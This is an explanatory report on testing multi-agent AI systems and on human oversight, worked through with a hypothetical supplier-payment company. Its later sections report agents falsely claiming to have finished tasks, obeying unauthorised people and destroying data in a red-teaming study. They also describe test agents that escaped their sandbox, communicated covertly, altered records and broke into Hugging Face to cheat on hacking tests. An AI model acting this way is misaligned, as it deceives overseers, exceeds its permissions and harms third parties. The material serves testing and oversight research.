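The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the oracle problem, in which the right result of a test may be unknown, ambiguous or impractical to work out. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, gets around this by comparing runs. Testers run the system once, change the input in a way whose effect they can predict, and run it again. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the simple example of a squaring function, which must return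 the same result for a number and its negative. Testers can check this without knowing the square.

The order in which invoices arrive should not change the total the company pays. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for €8,000 and then a corrected version for €10,000. If the agents receive them in this order, they pay €8,000 and then the remaining €2,000. If they receive the corrected version first, they pay €10,000 and then another €8,000. Because the totals differ, the testers can tell without asking the auditor that at least one of them is wrong.

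The same test misses an error that affects both runs equally. If the agents always pay both documents in full, they pay €18,000 in either order and pass.

It can also raise false alarms. Suppose one paying agent handles three genuine invoices from the same supplier on one day, for €12,000, €8,000 and €9,000. In this order, the first two payments reach the daily limit of €20,000, and the rule stops the third. If the €12,000 invoice comes last, the agent pays the other two, €17,000 in total, and the rule stops the €12,000 payment. The totals differ although the system works as designed, so the relation holds only when no limit applies. Terragni attaches a similar condition to a proposed test in which changing the order of the agents should not change the final answer.

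False alarms were common in the largest study of such tests on language models. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Terragni's group collected 191 relations from earlier research on language processing, turned 36 of them into automatic tests and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. When the group examined 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real failures. In other cases, rewording the input had changed its meaning, or both answers were acceptable. False alarms still occurred when a language model did the rewording.

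Payments are easier to compare than texts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares only the system's final state after each of two runs, such as a booked meeting, and ignores differences in wording or steps. The company could likewise compare the payments in the bank's records. For document workflows, *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) suggests the further relation that changing a document's format should not change the result. The company could test this by submitting the same invoice as a PDF and as a spreadsheet.

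### How FLARE fuzzes a multi-agent system

In metamorphic testing, someone still has to think of each relation. Fuzzing depends less on people's foresight because software generates and varies the tests. Traditional fuzzers mostly look for crashes, but a wrong payment usually doesn't crash anything. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzer for multi-agent systems that also looks for wrong behaviour.

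FLARE first uses a language model to write a specification of what the system is supposed to do, based on the program code, the agents' instructions and the descriptions of their tools. The specification covers how the agents depend on each other, when the system should stop, what each agent should do and how it should use its tools. A language model also lists the behaviours and the sequences of agents that the tests should cover. The list includes some misbehaviour, such as an agent that produces nothing for three turns or a conversation that continues after the work is finished.

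FLARE then runs the system on a set of tasks, most of them written by a language model. Between runs, it varies the system and keeps the tasks the same, because changing a task could change the right answer. It picks one agent at random and may change the model behind it or the amount of randomness in that model's output. If the agents can speak in any order, FLARE may also change their starting order.

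FLARE uses coverage to choose further tests. After each run, a language model matches the record of the run to the list of behaviours and sequences. FLARE becomes more likely to reuse the same task and the same type of change if the run covered something new, and less likely if it didn't.

When the time is up, one language model compares the records with the specification and reports violations. A second model reviews the reports, and the two exchange messages until they agree or reach the maximum number of rounds.

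Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 small open-source applications, each with 80 to 550 lines of code, built with Microsoft's AutoGen toolkit. It reported 61 failures. Five were crashes and 56 were wrong behaviour:

| Type of wrong behaviour | Failures reported |
|---|---|
| An agent did its own task wrongly | 25 |
| An agent misused a tool, left it out or could not recover when it failed | 16 |
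| The system stopped too early or not at all | 11 |
| Agents acted in the wrong order | 4 |

In one application, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome used data for Milan. In another, which makes short videos, the last agent had to speak twice in a row, once to produce the video and once to end the work. The settings did not allow this, so the system looped.

Three older fuzzers found between two and six crashes each and no wrong behaviour. The design of this comparison favours FLARE, because the older tools cannot detect wrong behaviour and may have triggered some of the same failures without reporting them. Coverage is a more informative measure: FLARE's tests covered 96.9% of the listed sequences of agents, compared with 87.4% for the best older tool, but the difference was only about one percentage point for the behaviour of individual agents.

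Hui and colleagues do not report how many of the 56 failures were false alarms. They had people check the specifications, and 61 of 64 parts were correct, but a model can still misjudge a run against a correct specification. When they ran FLARE with Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1, it reported 67 cases of wrong behaviour in the same applications. They attribute the increase to Gemini's better reasoning, but without a check of the reports, some of the additional failures could equally be false alarms.

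FLARE would probably miss several of the company's failures. Because it takes its specification from the system's own code and instructions, it would accept the daily limit for each agent as correct, even when a supplier receives €24,000. Unless one of the tasks happened to include a mixed document, it would not detect that the reader agent ignores credits. In the 16 applications, its tests never reached some of the code that handles edge cases, such as unusual symbols and extreme numbers. It can also report failures that don't matter to the company, because an agent may fail with a substitute model but not with the one in use.

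### Introducing faults on purpose

FLARE varies the agents but not their environment. With fault injection, testers disrupt messages, tools and services to see how the system responds. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool that can introduce faults when an agent sends or receives a message, calls a tool or calls its language model. For example, it can delay, drop or shorten a message, or make a tool return garbled data. It records runs with and without a fault in the same format, so testers can compare them step by step.

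Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The whole run took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was less than seven seconds, so a few runs account for most of the average. Chance may also explain part of the increase, since ChatDev's runs vary even without a delay and a short pause doesn't change the text that the agents read. A single run without the delay is therefore a poor basis for comparison.

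Testers can also plant defects in the agents' setup. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) lists fourteen kinds, such as removing a handover or lifting a ban on a tool. In its customer-service example, lifting one ban allows an agent that should only answer common questions to change seat bookings. The system can still answer most test requests, so tests that check only the answers may not detect the defect.

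The largest of these experiments concerns messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish seven classes of fault. A message can be late, lost, altered in meaning, incomplete, duplicated, out of order or in the wrong format. They tested some of these faults on 100 tasks, including web shopping, office work and programming, with three models and three team structures. They paired each run that contained a fault with a fault-free run that used the same task, model and team structure.

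The fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of these failed. In some cases the matching run without the fault failed too, so the fault may not have caused the failure. Among runs whose fault-free match succeeded, about 97% failed in two of the team structures, and between 37% and 62% failed in the third, depending on the model.

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the system continues after a fault without rejecting the message or stopping and the task then fails. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent, but the share depended heavily on the type of fault.

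| Fault | Possible example at the company | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a message missing | The invoice arrives without its number | 76.2% |
| Changed content | The amount is wrong | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives again | An agent receives yesterday's order | 10.0% |
| A request never arrives | The matching agent receives nothing to compare | 2.3% |
| A result arrives too late or never | The paying agents receive no matching result | 0% |

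An incomplete message is harder to notice than a missing one, which usually stops the work. However, the 76.2% partly reflects a strict definition of success, because some tasks required both the right answer and the evidence for it. In one silent failure the paper describes, the final answer was correct but three required pieces of evidence were missing.

### Which protections helped?

In the most robust team structure, the worker's evidence reached the deciding agent both directly and through a verifier. When the message to the verifier never arrived, this structure raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. It made almost no difference when the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence, because there was nothing to send by either route. Switching to this structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

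But the second route mostly prevented failures that were easy to notice. About half of its remaining failures were silent, compared with less than a fifth in the other structures.

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection on a smaller set of tasks. Resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates fixed 72 of the 106 failures that occurred without protection. Checking the evidence for gaps and inconsistencies, and fetching it again if necessary, fixed the other 34. The two groups did not overlap, so a system would need both protections to prevent all 106 failures. Fetching the evidence again worked only if a sound source remained. When the fault affected every route, all 18 runs failed even with the protection.

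A test that checks only the outcome can also miss problems. In a follow-up test, every faulted run with the second route succeeded without any protection, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence.

### One delayed confirmation, step by step

The company could test what happens when a payment confirmation arrives late. The testers recreate the morning when the bank was slow, with a simulated bank, the same €12,000 invoice and the same 30-second timeout. In the first run, the bank confirms the payment at once. In the second, everything is the same except that the confirmation takes 90 seconds. In the third, the payment also takes 90 seconds to appear in the bank's records. The results might look like this:

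| Run | Money sent | Did a rule raise an alarm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | €12,000 | No | Correct |
| Late confirmation, payment visible in the records | €12,000 | No | Correct, because the second agent finds the payment |
| Late confirmation, payment not yet in the records | €24,000 | No | Uncaught double payment |

The testers first confirm that the delay took effect, since a run that ends early would prove nothing. They then check both how much money went out and whether the monitor reacted, because the alarms alone would show nothing wrong in any run, and the money alone would reveal the double payment but not the gap in the rules. Both checks also need a run without a delay for comparison. If that run also produced a double payment, the delay would not be the cause. If a rule also raised an alarm in that run, the same alarm in a delayed run would not prove that the rule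 had detected the double payment.

The second and third runs differ only in what the agent can see when it checks. Testers who tried only the second run might conclude that the system handles late confirmations.

Because agents behave differently from run to run, the testers repeat the third run 20 times. If eight of these runs end in an uncaught double payment, the probability of one under these conditions is about 40%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 64%. To estimate how often real payments would fail this way, the company would again need to know how often such delays occur.

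### When is a fault-injection test valid evidence?

The second agent may pay again because it never looked at the records showing the first payment, though testers might conclude that it ignored them. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference in 1,191 faulted runs of simulated shop and airline agents. It counts a test as evidence that an agent ignored contrary information only if that information reached the agent before it first used the false statement.

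In one test fault, the airline's system reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs in the main analysis, the agent relied on the false report, for example by telling the customer that the change had gone through.

Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but in only 17 of those had they seen the unchanged reservation beforehand. In 57 they never saw it, and in 27 they saw it only after relying on the report. The paper's figures for the individual models imply that the evidence arrived in time in 57 of all 141 runs. Agents therefore relied on the false report in 17 of the 57 runs with timely evidence (30%) and in all 84 runs without it.

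These problems need different remedies. A company can require its agents to reread the record after every change, which addresses the 84 runs but not the 17. The models also differed in how often they saw the evidence in time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none of its 30, so the tests show almost nothing about how DeepSeek would treat evidence it had seen.

He and colleagues recommend reporting how many runs support each claim and treating later corrections separately. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end, but they had already relied on it. Similarly, an agent at the company that notices a double payment afterwards has corrected its view but has not recovered the money.

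Software that judges such runs also needs testing. One of the better automatic judges the researchers tried found 82% of the runs in which an agent had relied on the fault, but located the exact step in only 51%. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 30 agents that had encountered a fault without relying on it. Testers who check a judge only on clean runs would underestimate this error, because this judge wrongly flagged only 8 of 39 there.

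### Searching for a likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for a disturbance instead of having testers choose it, as they do in fault injection. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots when aircraft come too close to each other. They looked for simulated flights that ended in a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

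Such events are so rare that random simulations may never produce one. The search therefore controls the random events in the simulation, such as the behaviour of pilots or errors in the sensors. It tries a sequence of events, scores the result, and spends more of its later attempts on promising beginnings while still exploring others. A path scores well only if it ends in a failure, and among those paths, the more probable ones score higher. If the events in a path have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the search maximises

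log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …,

which is the same as maximising the product of the probabilities.

The probability of a failure matters because almost any system fails if enough goes wrong. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid the collision, so engineers learn little about the driving software from finding it.

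The company could search a simulation of its bank and suppliers in the same way. Suppose there are two known ways to pay an invoice twice. The first starts with a bank timeout and has a probability of 0.01%, as in the splitting example. In the second, a supplier sends two copies (0.5%) and they reach different agents within the same minute (1%), for a probability of 0.005%. A successful search would return the first, more likely path. But if there were ten more paths with a probability of 0.005% each, they would together be five times as likely as the first, so the most likely path can account for only a small part of the risk.

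The result also depends on the simulation. If the company assumed that the bank times out on 0.01% of payments instead of 1%, the search would favour the second path. If the simulation left out slow banks, the search could never find the first path, so a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

A second version of the method looks for cases where a new system fails but an older one does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with the collision avoidance system it was due to replace. After changing a model, the company could use it to find payments that only the new version gets wrong.

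### Letting people try anything

People can also notice failures that no specification, relation or simulation describes. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers work with a group of agents for two weeks and encouraged the researchers to find weaknesses. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and wide control over their own computers. The paper presents eleven case studies.

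The failures included obeying people who had no authority over them, disclosing private information, destroying data or software, using computing resources without limit, and passing unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One said it had deleted a confidential email, but it had instead disabled its owner's email program, and the message was still on the server.

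Other problems appeared without anyone trying to provoke them. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. Another mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, a failure that a tester probably would not have listed in advance.

Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates. Many of the researchers were looking for failures, and the set-up did not follow the security advice of the agent software's developers. The case studies show that these failures can happen, but a company with stricter settings and ordinary users might see them much less often. Open-ended tests are also hard to repeat, since another twenty people would try different things.

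### What each method needs, finds and cannot show

The methods differ most in what testers have to think of beforehand.

| Method | What it needs | What it finds | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | A relation that must hold between runs | Inconsistent results, even if nobody knows the right one | Errors that affect both runs alike |
| Fuzzing | A system that can run many times and a way to recognise failures | Failures in combinations that nobody wrote a test for | That inputs it did not try are safe |
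| Fault injection | A list of faults and clean runs for comparison | How a disturbance spreads and whether the monitor reacts | How often the disturbance occurs, or what unlisted faults would do |
| Adaptive stress testing | A simulator and the probabilities of disturbances | A likely sequence of events that ends in failure | The total failure probability |
| Open-ended human testing | People, time and an isolated system | Failures outside any list or specification | How common they are, or what others would have found |

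Metamorphic tests are the easiest place for the company to start, since a few relations between invoices can check thousands of runs. Fault injection is better for catching the double payment, which depends on timing and can't be seen in any single step.

Counting the failures that these methods find does not give a failure rate, because the count depends on how long testers search, where they look and how they recognise a failure. Suppose the company finds 50 different failures. One occurs in 1 of every 1,000 payments, and the other 49 each occur in 1 of every 10 million. At 10,000 payments a month, the first causes about ten wrong payments a month, while the other 49 together cause about one every 20 months. Fixing those 49 would shorten the company's list of known failures by 98% but hardly change the number of wrong payments.

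## What can human oversight add when an untested case occurs?

The claim about the least-tested edge case concerns systems without human oversight, which implies that a person would make a difference. At the payment company, a person already checks payments to unknown suppliers. But this person never saw the two €12,000 payments made for one invoice, and more people doing the same check would not have seen them either, because the supplier was known and no rule raised an alarm.

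### How a case reaches a person

People can approve actions beforehand, decide cases that a monitor passes to them, notice harm afterwards, or stop the system and reverse what it did, and each needs its own trigger.

| What the person does | What has to trigger it | What happens to a double payment that no rule flags |
|---|---|---|
| Approves actions beforehand | A list of actions that need approval | It goes out, unless payments of that size are on the list |
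| Decides escalated cases | An alarm, or an agent that asks for help | It never reaches the person |
| Notices harm afterwards | An audit, a complaint or a comparison of accounts | It may come to light days or months later |
| Stops or reverses the system's actions | Knowledge that something is wrong | Nothing, until someone notices |

Human approval works even if nobody foresaw the failure, as long as someone has listed the kind of action that could do harm. Singapore's official framework for agents lists four reasons to ask a person for approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. This list appears in the companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

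Bank transfers are hard to reverse, so a strict reading would require a person to approve all of the company's roughly 333 payments a day. At five minutes each, that would take almost 28 hours. If only payments above €10,000 needed approval, and 5% were that large, the work would take less than an hour and a half a day. The person would see both €12,000 payments and could catch the second if the screen also showed the first, but two payments of €9,000 would still go out without review.

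If people review only the cases that the monitor escalates, they can't stop the failures it misses. If the rules miss 90% of failures on corrected invoices, a person who judges every alarm perfectly can stop at most 10% of those failures. A person who recognises four out of five real alarms stops 8%, so better training could add at most two percentage points. Having a person review all 100 corrected invoices each month, flagged or not, would take about eight hours, and the review would cover all of those failures.

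To find the remaining failures, the company needs to run checks even when no alarm has gone off. Suppliers might report a mistake, but they have more reason to complain about a missing payment than a double one. The company can't rely on the agents' own reports either, because agents in Li's experiments reported success in most runs with a duplicate. The Singapore Consensus calls for continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent.

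### How well do people judge what they see?

A person who sees a failure may still approve it. With a failure probability of 0.001, someone who approved every payment without reading it would be right 999 times in 1,000 and would encounter a wrong payment only about once every three days.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored a simulated flight using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid with people who monitored it without one. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring and missed events that it failed to point out. Some also followed its wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it. This tendency, called automation bias, matters most for untested cases because an aid is most likely to miss them.

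Evidence about people who supervise AI agents is less direct. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both warn of approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation prompts and stop reading them. It also cites usage data from Anthropic, in which experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often than less experienced users did, but also interrupted them more often. Experienced users may have learned where problems occur, or they may give agents harder tasks. The data do not show how many failures either group caught.

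In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. They also describe a case from their fieldwork in a biology laboratory where checking the result was not enough. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly's speed for the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the benchmark's check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

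Reviewing steps takes far longer than checking results. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to find which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. If the company's agents wrote as much about every invoice, reading the messages for one day's payments would take about 167 hours.

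### Design oversight in, or automate it?

Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it is doing and have enough control over it, so a pause button alone isn't enough. They conclude that companies can't create oversight by adding a person to a finished system. They want the companies that build agents to show reviewers a few useful cues instead of complete logs, and the organisations that use agents to give reviewers time, training and the authority to halt a process.

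One researcher in the laboratory used such a cue. A fly's left and right front legs alternate when it walks, so he plotted their positions as two lines. If the lines did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis, whatever the cause. At the company, a daily comparison of the money sent to each supplier with the value of the goods received would also expose double payments, even if nobody had thought of their cause. Such cues can also miss errors. If an agent moved between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label could shift by one frame while the plot still looked plausible.

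Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents used. They favour automated monitoring, concentrated on the uses with the highest risk, because logging and examining every step is too expensive and security analysts already receive thousands of alerts a day. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one safety monitor from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged.

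They also answer the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that restrictions depend on someone predicting the failures, while monitoring is for failures that nobody predicted. This is only partly right, because an automated monitor also needs a way to recognise a failure. A case that passes the light check never gets the thorough one. Concentrating on high-risk uses has a similar weakness, because designers assign the risk levels before they know about the unforeseen case.

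The two positions overlap, since Srikumar and Nguyen accept that people must still judge what the monitors flag, and Passi and Singh don't want users to watch everything. But Passi and Singh's evidence comes mainly from specialists who had time to examine an agent's work, and it does not measure how many failures oversight prevents. A company with 10,000 payments a month has to use automated checks. It should also have a person examine a random sample of payments that raised no alarm, because that sample is its only routine evidence of what the monitors miss.

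### What is early detection worth?

If the agents fail on one payment in 1,000, about ten failures accumulate in 30 days, but only about 0.7 in two days. Finding and fixing the fault within two days instead of 30 therefore reduces the damage as much as making the failure 15 times rarer. The company would need 45,000 failure-free tests instead of 3,000 to show that the failure is that rare.

The company won't necessarily notice the first failure, however. If someone notices each failure with probability *d*, independently of the others, the average number of failures up to and including the first one noticed is

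1/*d*.

| How the company looks for failures | Chance of noticing each one | Average number until the first is noticed | Average time at one failure every three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor checks a random 2% of payments | 2% | 50 | 150 days |
| A person correctly judges every alarm from rules that miss 90% of failures | 10% | 10 | 30 days |
| Staff compare payments with suppliers' account statements, which reveals 90% of failures | 90% | 1.1 | 3 days, plus the wait for the statements |

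The expected number of failures by the time anyone finds the fault, 1/*d*, does not depend on how often the fault occurs. A fault that is ten times rarer but equally hard to notice causes the same number of failures on average before it is found, but over ten times as long. A rare fault can therefore do as much undetected harm as a common one if the system stays in use long enough.

The random audit finds failures that neither the rules nor the statements would reveal, although it looks poor in this table. It takes about 17 hours a month. The auditor can improve it by checking unusual payments more often than routine ones.

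Failures continue while people investigate. If one occurs every three days, a week's delay adds about two more failures. But if a change to the model made every payment wrong, a week's delay would add more than 2,300. For sudden, widespread faults, responding quickly matters more than having a sensitive monitor.

### Limits that work on unknown failures

Early detection doesn't help if the first failure is ruinous, so the company also needs to limit the harm any single fault can do. Some limits work even if nobody can predict the fault.

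One option is to make actions reversible for a while. The company could hold all approved payments until four in the afternoon before sending them to the bank. Two payments for the same invoice would wait in the same list for hours, and a person or a simple program could cancel one. Every supplier would be paid a few hours later as a result. The Singapore Consensus describes similar proposals for agents in general, such as grouping actions so that people can undo them together. It also recommends responses between doing nothing and shutting everything down, such as slowing an agent's use of tools or cutting off its access to sensitive resources. The agent must not be able to tamper with these controls.

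A spending limit caps the loss from any fault, but it has to leave room for normal business. Suppose the company sends €1 million on an ordinary day and limits all agents together to €1.3 million. If a fault sent every payment twice, the agents would reach the limit after about €650,000 in duplicates. That is less than the €1 million they would send without a limit, but still a severe loss. A single extra payment of €12,000 would leave the day's total well below the limit. A tighter limit on kinds of payment that do not appear in the records would help more, such as €5,000 a day in total.

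With gradual release, a new version of the system first handles only a small share of the work. If it processes 5% of invoices and gets one in ten wrong, it makes fewer than two wrong payments a day instead of 33. But gradual release delays the discovery of rare failures. The company receives about ten mixed documents a month, and a random 5% of that month's invoices has a 61% chance of containing none of them. The company should send all ten to the new version and have a person check each result before payment, which takes less than an hour.

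The Singapore Consensus supports relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible only if the company keeps separate records for each kind of case. Otherwise, the company could stop checking mixed documents after 3,000 correct routine payments, even if the agents had never processed a mixed document.

The system can also pause for a person to check when a case looks new or when its parts disagree. By the earlier estimate from the payment log, about 80 payments a month would be of kinds nobody had seen, and a person could check them all in under seven hours. Like rules that deny by default, pausing for new cases works only if the software recognises them as new. Disagreement between a rule and a language model is also a useful signal, unless both rely on the same misread amount.

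### Alerts before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, which is a different kind of failure from misreading an invoice, but the response is relevant because people had to judge a situation they had not expected.

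Several of OpenAI's assumptions turned out to be wrong. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had relied on the agents having no direct internet connection. It also had not intended to set impossible tasks, but 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents were not supposed to communicate at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them did, and about 700 joined the attack.

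OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alarms both before and after the break-in, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

| Date of alert | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not necessary |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline and added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
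| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | They linked it to Hugging Face the next day and stopped the test |

OpenAI thus took 23 days from the June alert to halt the test permanently, and nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. Hugging Face was faster and, according to METR, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company detected the intrusion largely with AI, and SecurityBrief UK adds that a language model sorted the security signals that revealed it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data.

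In June, the monitor worked and the case reached staff, who identified the right test but judged the activity harmless enough to continue. OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. A reviewer who shares the designers' assumptions can therefore misjudge the cases that those assumptions leave out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing warnings and failing to act on them, while OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June test alone might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents responsible came from tests that began on or after 7 July.

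OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. When it later applied its automatic reviewer to records of the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI ran this preliminary test itself, on failures it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how well the reviewer would detect unfamiliar ones.

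The investigation also showed how hard it is for people to examine agents' work afterwards. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. One automated search for altered records found 96 cases but missed others that the investigators knew about. METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the dates of the alerts come from OpenAI's own account.

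Fewer details are public about other incidents. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Published incidents are a selected sample, because someone has to notice a failure, trace it to an agent and decide to disclose it. METR acknowledges that critical reports might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, although it stands by its findings. The sample excludes failures that nobody has noticed, so its detection times probably make detection look faster than it is. Cases in which a person prevented the harm may also be missing, because there is less to report.

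### What law and expert guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, interrupt them, decide not to use them, and disregard or reverse their output. The article also mentions automation bias and the need to detect unexpected behaviour. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A system that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

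The Singapore Consensus has no legal force but covers agents more specifically. It notes that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It describes practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than those taken from ordinary security engineering. Its companion report also deals mainly with known categories of risk, and lists finding new ones as an open problem.
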